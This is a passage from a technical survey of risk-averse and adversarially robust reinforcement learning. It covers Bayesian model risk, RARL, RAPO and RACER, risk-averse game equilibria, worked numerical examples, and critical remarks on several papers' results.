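The gamble has a standard deviation of 18, so at level 0.15 the deduction after $n$ plays is about $28/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.8 after 100 plays and 0.28 after 10,000. If a tenth of the recorded plays are losses, the agent starts accepting the gamble after about 50 plays. The random error in the posterior mean shrinks at the same rate as the deduction, so in this one-step problem the cautious value falls below the true mean about 94% of the time, however large the sample.

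Wang and Zhou also use the posterior to explore. At level $\alpha$, their algorithm draws about $1/\alpha$ models and scores each action in each state by the worst of them. At level 1 it draws one model and is the same as Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. They tested it on a version of Frozen Lake in which an agent that falls into a hole escapes with a fixed but unknown probability at each attempt. Over 500 repetitions, levels 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 all gave lower regret than Thompson sampling. Avoiding holes is a good policy only if they are hard to leave, and the best of the four levels they tried was 0.01 when the escape probability was 0.1, but 0.2 when it was 0.6 or 0.8.

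In a second test, with ten options of uncertain reward, a strongly cautious agent (level 0.1) had the lowest regret after 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000. The tests do not isolate the effect of caution, because a lower level also means more draws, which makes the agent's choices less random. Wang and Zhou did not include a risk-neutral agent that averages the same number of draws. More draws also take more computing time. Level 0.01 took 253 seconds, compared with 10 for Thompson sampling.

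Other papers change the risk measure or the quantity it is applied to. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses a quantile of the posterior. The agent is wary of rarely tried actions when the quantile is below the median and favours them when it is above, so this one parameter controls both caution and optimistic exploration. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) keeps a coherent measure over the posterior but replaces expected cost with a general convex loss. The problem reduces to an ordinary MDP when the model is known and the loss is linear.

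Applying the measure at every step adds extra caution, as rectangular sets do, because it treats the model as if it were redrawn each time. For the robot that crosses 20 tiles, applying the measure at level 0.15 to each step raises the chance of slipping on each tile from 0.1 to about 0.139, which gives an expected 2.78 slips per crossing. Applying it once to the whole crossing gives only 2.17 if the measurement errors are independent. EPOpt avoids this extra caution by keeping the same model for a whole run.

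### Robustness from one training environment

EPOpt needs a simulator with adjustable settings. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement by generating alternative models from ordinary training data. Their distribution of models represents differences between training and deployment, so they do not expect more training data to shrink it. A robot that will carry different loads for different customers faces this kind of uncertainty.

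For each recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, the method creates five alternative next states by multiplying each coordinate of the move by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It estimates the value of each state, sorts the values and takes a weighted average that gives the most weight to the worst. This average is a coherent distortion risk measure, meaning a weighted average of quantiles in which worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones. CVaR is one example. Queeney and Benosman use another, the Wang transform, which here gives weights of about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06 from worst to best. The agent learns from this average as it would from any temporal-difference target. A second network does the same for safety costs, treating the highest costs as the worst.

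The exact version of the problem is provably equivalent to one in which an adversary reweights the models separately for each state and action. A weighted average of next-state distributions is itself a next-state distribution, so the problem is also a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular uncertainty set. The program sorts five numbers instead of computing the adversary's choice.

The sorting is approximate. The theory applies the risk measure to each model's expected next value, but the program uses one sampled next state and action per model, so some of the randomness in the policy's actions counts as model risk.

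Queeney and Benosman tested five simulated tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. Each task limited the total safety cost to 100 over 1,000 steps. They trained five policies per task and tested them with altered pole lengths, torso lengths or torso densities. All methods used the same safe learning algorithm. Domain randomisation trains on a simulator with randomly varied settings and maximises the average return. The adversarial baseline lets a second network choose harmful actions 5% of the time during training. Rewards and costs are relative to ordinary safe learning.

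| Method | Policies within the safety limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed models, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Perturbed models, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

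As with EPOpt, most of the benefit comes from training on varied models. Using the perturbed models with a plain average accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points gained over ordinary safe learning, and risk aversion adds the other six. Risk aversion does more to reduce the size of the violations, cutting the relative cost from 0.67 to 0.51. The method is about as safe as adversarial training and does not require anyone to disturb the robot while it learns.

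### Caution about the model and about chance

So far the agent has been risk-neutral about the randomness within each model. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses two risk measures, an inner one for outcomes and an outer one for models. In its example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. The inner measure is CVaR at level 0.05 under each candidate distribution, and the outer measure is CVaR at level 0.5 across the candidates.

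In the three-model gamble, inner CVaR at level 0.15 gives −10, −30 and −50. Outer CVaR at level 0.5 weights these by 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives −38. An agent that first merges the models into one distribution gets −30, the same as for a known loss probability of 0.1, so only the two-layer agent prefers the known probability, as in Ellsberg's thought experiment. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) also uses two layers, with law-invariant risk measures and a policy that depends on the current posterior.

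Other designs apply a risk measure to chance outcomes and set a hard limit on how far the model can depart from the nominal one. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, seek the best static CVaR when each transition probability may be up to $K$ times its nominal value. They argue that this is equivalent to maximising CVaR under the nominal model at the lower level $\alpha/K$. The equivalence holds for a single step. For example, with $K=2$, the loss probability in the gamble can double from 0.1 to 0.2, and CVaR at level 0.3 is then −30, the same as nominal CVaR at level 0.15.

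But the equivalence fails over longer runs, because the adversary can use the factor $K$ again at every step. For two plays, the worst CVaR at level 0.3 is −48, while the nominal CVaR at level 0.15 is −44. The converted problem therefore understates the risk. Ni and Lai also propose solving it with the recursion on risk levels, which Hau and colleagues had already shown to overstate the best achievable CVaR.

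Their experiment uses the obstacle grid from Chow and colleagues, with a level of 0.48 and $K=2$, which gives a converted level of 0.24. The computed path became longer, but they describe it as running closer to the obstacles, which is odd for a more cautious agent. They report no test runs under altered dynamics.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) instead places a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the agent's future costs. At each step, the agent applies a distortion measure to the worst distribution in the ball. With a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ and CVaR at level $\alpha$, this lowers every action's value by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the best policy does not change. The paper therefore requires every distribution in the set to have the same mean and variance as the original, so the adversary can change only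 its shape.

This restriction makes robustness affect the policy, but it also brings back a defect of variance. For a large enough radius, the one-step value becomes the mean minus $\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1}$ standard deviations. This multiplier is 2.38 at level $\alpha = 0.15$, so the free lottery ticket with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 has a value of about −61. An agent would therefore throw the ticket away, which violates monotonicity, although Coache and Jaimungal state that the measure is monotone.

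Coache and Jaimungal tested the method on a portfolio of eight stocks, rebalanced over 12 periods in six months, with prices simulated from a model fitted to market data. The one-step risk measures were mild, averaging the worst 90% or the worst 80% of outcomes. Without robustness, the agent held a mix of high-return and low-volatility stocks. As the radius grew, the portfolio moved towards equal weights and profits fell. All the reported profits come from this simulated market, so the experiment measures the profit lost through robustness but not the benefit of robustness when the market changes. They suggest building a second market for testing and choosing the smallest radius that performs reasonably well in it.

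### When the true model is missing

A coherent measure over models can only reweight the models that $\mu$ includes. If the designer of the three-model gamble leaves out the true loss probability, 0.2, CVaR over the other two models is at least 4 at every level, but the true mean is −2. More data make the false assurance worse, because Bayes' rule moves the weight to the model with loss probability 0.1, the closer of the two remaining models, and the measured model risk falls to zero.

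Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the safety of their policies depends on the chosen distribution. In their baseline that randomised the wrong parameter, such as the pole's mass when its length would change, only 55% of policies stayed within the limit, barely more than with no randomisation.

The distribution can still be useful without containing the exact change. The generic perturbations reached 80% with no information about which parameter would vary in the tests. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the hopper's torso mass at 6 in training and varied only the other parameters, the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass also varied. But these are moderate changes to mechanical systems, and rescaling a car's recorded movements by 20% would not prepare the car for a burst tyre.

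A broader prior is another remedy. Wang and Zhou's theorem starts from a uniform prior over all next-state distributions, so enough data will correct any initial error in the probabilities. But the prior still covers only the states the designer listed, and a broad prior makes the agent more cautious until it has enough data.

The designer can also test the models against the data. If the true loss probability is 0.2, a thousand plays will produce about 200 losses, more than ten standard deviations above the 100 expected under the closer remaining model. This check has to be run separately because the risk measure uses only the relative weights of the models.

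Rajeswaran and colleagues go further and correct the distribution during use. They started the hopper with a distribution far from the true mass and friction, then reweighted candidate models after each real run according to how well they explained it. The hopper could move without falling after 5 runs and had a good policy after 11, whereas learning from scratch without a model would have taken more than 20,000. The early runs still relied on the wrong distribution, which would be dangerous for a robot that could break in a single fall. The correction also works poorly if the candidates are drawn from a prior that makes the true values very unlikely. In this test, they were drawn uniformly instead, which helps only if the range includes the true values.

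## Training against a learned adversary

All the methods so far need someone to supply the alternative models, or at least a rule for generating them. Adversarial training instead uses a second neural network that learns how to make the agent fail. The adversary in the dual representation was only a mathematical device, but here it is a program that pushes the robot, takes over its controls or alters its transitions.

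### Two networks and one reward

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known version, usually called RARL. At each step the agent draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi$, the adversary draws a disturbance $w_t$ from its policy $\nu$, and the next state depends on both. Whatever the agent earns, the adversary loses:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t,w_t).$$

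Training alternates between the two players:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run both policies together, and update the agent to raise the return. Repeat for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the agent fixed, collect new runs, and update the adversary to lower the return.
3. Go back to step 1 until neither policy changes much.

The adversary applies forces because many modelling errors act like forces. Unexpected friction, for instance, pushes against the direction of motion. The designer therefore doesn't have to list every mass and friction coefficient that might be wrong. In simulated experiments, the adversary pushed a hopping robot on its foot, a two-legged walker on both feet, and a cheetah-like robot on its torso and feet.

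Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with the same learning algorithm without an adversary, training 50 policies per task. In tests with no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 7% higher than the best baseline policy on the cheetah and 8% higher on the walker, but about 1% lower on the hopper and a swimming robot. When the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction, the RARL policies generally kept more of their return.

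Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an adversary trained only to lower the average return does not actively seek catastrophes. They trained ten value estimates each for the agent and the adversary, and measured risk as the variance between them. The agent subtracted 0.1 times this variance from the value of each action, and the adversary added it. In a driving simulator, the adversary controlled the car for one step after every ten steps by the agent. The penalty for a crash or a stuck car was 2.5. The table gives each method's best average catastrophe reward per episode.

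| Training | No perturbation | Random perturbations | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten estimates, no perturbation | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random perturbations | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random perturbations, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Learned adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Learned adversary, variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The variance terms helped a great deal against a trained adversary when the agent had also trained against one, and hardly at all otherwise. But penalising variance between estimates violates monotonicity, as penalising the variance of returns does, so the agent may reject an action merely because some of its networks give it high value estimates.

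### When an adversary computes a risk measure

Let $q_w$ be the distribution of the next state when the adversary picks $w$ after seeing state $s$ and action $a$. The agent's worst-case expected value is then $\min_w \mathbb{E}_{q_w}[V]$. This equals a given coherent risk measure for every $V$ exactly when the distributions $q_w$, together with their mixtures and limits, make up that measure's risk envelope. For a convex measure with penalty $D$, the value becomes $\min_w\{\mathbb{E}_{q_w}[V] + c(w)\}$, where $c(w) = D(q_w)$ and the adversary must be able to produce the worst-case distribution for every $V$. These conditions give nested risk. For static risk, the constraint on the adversary must cover the whole run.

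RARL meets neither condition. Pinto and colleagues start from CVaR over models but replace the level $\alpha$ with the size of the adversary's force, arguing that a stronger adversary "optimizes for lower percentiles". However, a percentile requires a distribution over models, and they never specify one.

Suppose two robots are each certain to earn 0 under the nominal model, but one is in the middle of a wide floor and the other is beside a cliff, where a fall gives a reward of −50. CVaR, EVaR and entropic risk give both robots a value of 0 at every risk level. An adversary that can push a robot one metre gives the second a value of −50, and the designer may want this caution. The minimum over a fixed set of pushes is coherent in the formal sense, as is the minimum over a Wasserstein set. However, it is not a risk measure of the nominal return, and no risk level corresponds to the one-metre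 limit on pushes.

RARL also differs from one-step risk in timing, because both players move at once and the adversary cannot react to the agent's action. RARL's uncertainty set is therefore rectangular by state only, whereas one-step risk requires one that is rectangular by state and action.

In one well-known case, training against an adversary that applies forces does match optimising a risk measure. If the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the best controller under entropic risk is also the best controller against an adversary penalised for the square of its force. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) build their learning method on this equivalence in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*.

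One step is enough to see how it works. Suppose a robot's expected next position is $m$ metres from its target, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the cost is $p$ times the squared distance. Shifting the mean of the noise by $w$ has a KL divergence of $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the penalty for entropic risk is $w^2/(2\beta\sigma^2)$. The adversary's problem is

$$\max_w \Big\{p\,(m+w)^2 - \frac{w^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}\Big\} = \frac{p\,m^2}{1 - 2\beta\sigma^2 p}.$$

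The entropic cost is the same expression plus a constant that does not depend on $m$, so both objectives favour the same actions, though their values differ. With $p = \sigma = m = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the force adversary pushes the robot another 1.5 metres for a net cost of 2.5, while the entropic cost is about 4.0. The entropic cost is higher because the full adversary in the dual representation also keeps the noise and increases its variance.

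The formula fails at $\beta = 0.5$, where the adversary's gain from each push is at least as large as the penalty for it. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) shows that the risk-sensitive objective is undefined once the penalty is too weak. *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for every step of a longer run. More noise or more risk aversion makes this condition harder to satisfy.

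*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) explains that removing the noise and replacing the penalty with a limit on the adversary's average power gives the $H_\infty$ problem of control theory. $H_\infty$ control inspired RARL. Without noise, a risk measure has no nominal distribution to reweight.

### What the guarantees cover

If training found the agent's exact equilibrium policy, that policy's return would be at least the equilibrium value against any forces of the permitted size at the permitted points. This guarantee does not cover every modelling error. Extra weight in the hopper's torso, for example, acts as a force on the torso, which a push on the foot cannot in general reproduce. The tests with altered masses therefore provide evidence of robustness beyond what the game guarantees.

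In practice, training also stops before it reaches the equilibrium. If the adversary has not found the most damaging force, the agent's measured return is higher than its true worst case. A robust dynamic program errs on the safe side, because its worst-case value is a lower bound on the return under the true model whenever the uncertainty set contains that model.

Nor would it help to drop the limits and ask for an agent that adapts to anything. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary choose new dynamics for every episode. In their example, the best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 0.4, while a policy with memory has a loss of 0, because early moves reveal which dynamics are in force. They then prove that regret relative to the best fixed policy with memory must grow as

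$$\sqrt{(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^K\, T}$$

over $T$ episodes of $K$ steps, and give an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the average regret per episode falls below one only after about $10^{16}$ episodes, ignoring constants. A useful guarantee therefore has to restrict the adversary, and its worth depends on how well the restriction describes real errors.

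### Unstable training

Alternating updates can fail even in a one-dimensional problem with exact gradients. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used the system

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t,$$

where the agent chooses $u$ to keep $x$ near zero. The cost per step is $x^2 + u^2 - 2.07\,w^2$, and the last term charges the adversary for its disturbance. Let the agent play $u = kx$ and the adversary $w = -Lx$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $2.7 - 0.45k + 0.15L$, and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is at $k \approx 5.50$ and $L \approx 0.88$.

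Suppose the agent starts at $k = 4.6$. Without a disturbance, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.63, so the system is stable. But the adversary can raise $L$ towards 2.47, where the factor reaches 1 and the total cost grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no best response to converge to, and its updates make the system unstable.

Starting at $k = 6.6$ avoids this problem, and the adversary settles at $L \approx -2.56$. When the agent then updates against this fixed adversary, the system becomes unstable again, because the penalty on disturbances is subtracted from the agent's cost. At this $L$, the cost per step is $(k^2 - 12.6)\,x^2$, which is negative once $k$ falls below about 3.55. The agent then minimises its cost by letting $x$ grow, which increases the adversary's penalty, and $k$ drifts towards the stability boundary at 2.92.

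Zhang, Hu and Başar start from a policy that already withstands its own worst-case disturbance, and recompute the adversary's best response after every small update of the agent. They prove that this method converges to the equilibrium and that every intermediate policy keeps the system stable. The 2021 paper on derivative-free optimisation extends the approach to learning from sampled runs over a finite horizon. Both results cover only linear systems.

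RARL limits the adversary's forces without penalising their use, so its agent cannot exploit such a penalty in this way. The agent can still be too weak early in training to withstand the adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning to keep the system stable. They warn that too strong an adversary can make the final policy less robust, so they constrain training to keep the system stable.

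### Overcaution

A robot cannot learn to walk if the adversary can always knock it over. Pan and colleagues found that their driving agent never earned any reward when the adversary was present from the start, so they first trained the agent alone for 550,000 steps. The linear example shows a milder form of the problem. The adversary multiplies the penalty on distance by $1/(1-2\beta\sigma^2p)$, which is 2.5 at $\beta = 0.3$, 10 at 0.45 and 50 at 0.49. Close to the limit, a small increase in the adversary's strength makes the controller use far more effort to stay near its target.

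The usual remedies weaken or delay the adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) regularises the adversary so that training gets harder as the agent improves. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes limiting attacks on the agent's actions by either letting the adversary act only occasionally or having it add a constant perturbation.

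Some of the excess caution comes from the learning algorithm. Many actor-critic methods train two value estimates and use the lower one to counteract overestimation. According to *UACER* (2025), attacks make value estimates fluctuate, and this simple pessimism can then hinder learning. *UACER* uses a larger, more varied group of critics and changes the weight it gives to their disagreement during training.

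### Robustness only to the adversary met

If the adversary always pushes from the left, the agent can learn to lean left, and will fall when a push comes from the right. Pinto and colleagues keep retraining the adversary for this reason. But the agent may then lose its defence against each old attack as it learns to resist the new one, so the two may keep repeating the same attacks and defences.

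The driving results show that robustness gained in training can be narrow. The agent trained with random perturbations and the variance penalty had a catastrophe reward of −0.4 under random perturbations, but −2.0 against a trained adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) train the agent against several adversaries instead of one. This exposes it to more attacks, but only those that some adversary in the population has learned.

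A fair test therefore requires freezing the agent and training a new adversary against it. The result is only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case performance, because the new adversary may also miss the strongest attack.

### Replacing the search with a temperature

In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue that any adversary that searches through candidate perturbations will miss some that lie between them. Their method, RAPO, limits the next-state distribution to a KL ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the nominal one. The worst-case average is then EVaR at level $e^{-\varepsilon}$, so this adversary does compute a risk measure. The dual formula replaces the search over distributions with one over a single number, the inverse temperature $\beta$. The best $\beta$ differs between states and actions, and finding it each time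 is slow, so a network predicts it. Kim and Sreenath prove that an error of $\delta$ in the prediction changes the value only in proportion to $\delta^2$.

The network's contribution is unclear. In the published algorithm, a bisection search corrects each prediction to fit the KL limit before the agent uses it, which brings back the computation that the network was meant to save. If the correction is exact, the network's loss is also flat at the corrected value, so it provides no gradient for training the network. Removing the network reduced robustness in the experiments, but Kim and Sreenath attribute this to the small number of search steps they allowed in its place.

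The simulators are deterministic, so all the variation in the next state comes from an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. RAPO also reweights this ensemble as a whole. Each model's weight is proportional to its prior weight times $e^{-\beta' h}$, where $h$ is the average value of the states the model leads to and a second KL limit determines $\beta'$. Without this reweighting, values at extreme parameter settings stayed low throughout training.

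Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on four simulated walking and running robots, scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. Training covered 0.8 to 1.2. The baselines were PPO (a standard policy gradient method), PPO trained on randomly varied models, EPOpt and RARL. On the two-legged walker, RAPO's returns were close to PPO's inside the training range and much higher than any baseline's outside it.

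A harder task was to fly a quadrotor with a load hanging from a cable. Training used loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 metres long. The shifted test doubled both maximums and the range of random forces.

| Method | Crashes in shifted test | Error in shifted test (cm) | Error in training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO, varied models | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
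| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The gain clearly extends beyond the range of the training perturbations, with almost no loss of performance inside it. The crash rates are less reliable. They supposedly come from 20 episodes each, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. Zero crashes in 20 flights would also be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. The shifted test was also run in a simulator and only enlarges quantities that already varied in training.

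### Sparing an agent that is about to fall

RACER, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, keeps the force adversary but discourages it from pushing an agent that is already in trouble. Under ordinary adversarial training, their simulated walker spent much of its time slumped and barely moving. They changed the adversary's reward from $-r$ to

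$$-\big(r + R(s)\big),$$

where $R(s)$ adds up how far the state is past certain danger thresholds, such as a torso height below 1.2 for the walker. The second change is a small penalty on disagreement between the two critics, so that taking the lower estimate does less harm.

$R(s)$ penalises the adversary according to the state the agent reaches, using thresholds that the designers set by hand for each task. Despite the name "risk-sensitive", it is not the penalty of a convex risk measure, which penalises the adversary for departing from the nominal dynamics. Because the agent's reward does not include $R(s)$, the game is no longer zero-sum and its equilibrium does not give a worst-case return, so RACER is better understood as a way to make training more useful.

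After training, Wu and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows mean scores and standard deviations over five training runs. QARL, the method they built RACER on, starts with a nearly random adversary and gradually makes it less random.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
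| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cart and pole | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but with five runs, its lead over the better of the two baselines is never more than about 1.4 standard errors. Two other baselines, one that increases attack strength on a fixed schedule and one with noisy updates, scored lower still.

Wu and colleagues also tested RACER with no adversary present, varying physical properties such as mass and friction instead of applying the forces used in training. RACER again had the highest average scores, but its results depended erratically on the weight of the critic penalty. Compared with no penalty, a weight of 0.01 raised scores on all four tasks, 0.001 lowered them on all four, and 0.0001, the value they chose, raised them again. A real effect of the penalty would be unlikely to reverse twice,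 so much of the variation is probably chance, and the evidence that RACER's gains carry over from forces to changed physics is weak.

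## Opponents with their own goals

The adversaries so far aimed only to lower the agent's return, but most other agents have their own goals. A rival firm or another driver may hurt the agent while pursuing those goals, by mistake, or not at all. An agent that assumes the worst of everyone gives up most of what it could gain from dealing with them. The dual representation of convex risk measures offers a compromise, in which the agent starts from the strategies it expects others to follow and assumes that they may deviate from those strategies at a penalty.

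### A penalty on unexpected play

In a matrix game, each player picks an action without seeing the others' choices, and player $i$ receives a payoff $R_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ that depends on its own action $a_i$ and the others' actions $a_{-i}$. A strategy $\pi_i$ is a probability distribution over actions. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, apply a convex risk measure to the randomness in the others' choices. In the sign convention for returns, player $i$'s risk-adjusted payoff is

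$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i,\; a_{-i}\sim p}\big[R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big] + D_i(p, \pi_{-i})\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is what the others are expected to do, $p$ is what an imagined adversary makes them do instead, and $D_i$ is the penalty for the difference. If $D_i$ is the KL divergence divided by $\beta$, the result is entropic risk. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that, as usual, it approaches the expected payoff as $\beta$ goes to zero and the worst case over the others' actions as $\beta$ grows without bound. As before, the worst case covers only actions that have positive probability under $\pi_{-i}$.

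The earlier gamble becomes a game if an opponent decides the outcome. The agent accepts or declines, and the opponent chooses a fair or harmful action. Accepting earns the agent 10 if the action is fair and −50 if it is harmful, and declining earns 0. If the opponent chooses the harmful action with probability 0.1, always accepting has an expected payoff of 4 and, at $\beta = 0.05$, a risk-adjusted payoff of −11.4, the same as when chance decided the outcome.

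Unlike chance, an opponent with its own goals can change its behaviour in response to the agent's caution. Suppose harmful play lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 and raises it by 5 if the agent accepts, while fair play gives it 0. If both players are risk-neutral, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The agent accepts one time in five, which makes the opponent indifferent between its actions, and the opponent plays the harmful action one time in six, which makes the agent indifferent. If the agent instead has $\beta = 0.05$, it still accepts one time in five, because the opponent's payoffs have not changed, but the probability of harmful play falls to about 0.1.

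### Why players must not fear their own randomness

The formula for $U_i$ takes an ordinary average over the player's own action. It treats an agent that accepts the gamble one time in five as if it held a fifth of the gamble, so its good and bad outcomes offset each other. Mazumdar and colleagues also define a second version, which applies the risk measure to each action separately and then averages, as Zhang and colleagues do for a single agent. A third option, as in Ruszczyński's formulation, is to treat the agent's random choice of action as another source of risk. The table gives the agent's payoff under each definition when $\beta = 0.05$ and the opponent plays the harmful action with probability 0.1.

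| Probability of accepting | Average over own action, then risk | Risk of each action, then average | Risk of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −5.7 | −6.5 |
| 1 | −11.4 | −11.4 | −11.4 |

Mazumdar and colleagues describe the first version as the more conservative of the two. But as the table shows, the convexity axiom ensures that, for any given strategies, the first version's value is always at least as high as the second's.

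Both of their versions guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but the third does not. Mazumdar and colleagues cite a result by Fiat and Papadimitriou that players averse to all randomness may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, and that deciding whether one exists can be NP-complete.

The gamble has no equilibrium if the agent applies CVaR at level 0.15 to all the randomness, including its own. When the opponent plays the harmful action with probability 0.025, accepting and declining are both worth 0, but accepting one time in five is worth −1.7, because it combines the rare loss with many outcomes of 0 and few wins. The agent therefore always chooses a single action. If it always accepts, the opponent always plays the harmful action, and the agent should decline. If it always declines, the opponent always plays fair, and the agent should accept. Under either of the first two definitions,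 the agent is willing to mix the two actions, which restores the equilibrium.

Entropic risk is an exception. When it is computed over all the randomness, maximising it is the same as maximising an expected exponential utility, so Nash's original existence theorem still applies.

### Two problems with Nash equilibria

Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even for two players. The problem is PPAD-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Some cases are easy, such as two-player zero-sum games, but Mazumdar and colleagues show that such a game may no longer be zero-sum when both players are risk-averse, because the same change may then benefit both.

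Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to find. Such an equilibrium is a joint distribution over all players' actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. But the players need a shared signal to coordinate on it, and it may include actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

A Nash equilibrium can also jump when payoffs barely change. In an example from Gonzales and colleagues, two players each receive 1 if both choose the first action, $\alpha$ if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. A program that selects the better one switches both players from the first action to the second as $\alpha$ goes from 0.99 to 1.01. In reinforcement learning the payoffs are estimates, so small errors can flip the computed strategies from one episode to the next. The selection rule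 is partly responsible for the jump in this game, although Gonzales and colleagues say that the rule is not to blame. A program that always picked the first action would never jump, but it would leave the players with 1 each even if $\alpha$ were 100.

### Quantal response

A quantal response replaces the single best action with a probability for every action. The probabilities change continuously with the payoffs, and a better action always gets a higher probability than a worse one. The idea comes from behavioural economics, as a model of people who usually but not always choose what is best for them. The most common form, the logit response, is

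$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{b} e^{u(b)/\varepsilon}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of randomness. If accepting is worth 4 and declining 0, the player accepts 98% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 60% of the time at $\varepsilon = 10$. (Gonzales and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse of this quantity.)

The logit response is also the strategy that maximises the expected payoff minus $\varepsilon\,\nu(\pi_i)$, where $\nu(\pi_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\pi_i(a)$ is the negative entropy. Other strictly convex functions $\nu$ give other quantal responses. For example, the log-barrier, $-\sum_a \log \pi_i(a)$, heavily penalises probabilities close to zero.

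A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium combines this randomness with the risk-adjusted payoff. It is a set of strategies $\pi^*$ in which every player $i$ maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) - \varepsilon_i\,\nu_i(\pi_i).$$

Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game. Mazumdar and colleagues also prove that it can be computed efficiently, whatever the payoffs, if the players are risk-averse enough and their play is random enough.

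### One adversary per player

Their proof makes the imagined adversaries into players. A two-player game becomes a four-player game, in which adversary $i$ chooses the distribution $p_i$ that player $i$ fears. Player $i$ receives

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\,p_i}[R_i] + D_i(p_i,\pi_{-i}) - \varepsilon_i\,\nu_i(\pi_i),$$

and adversary $i$ receives

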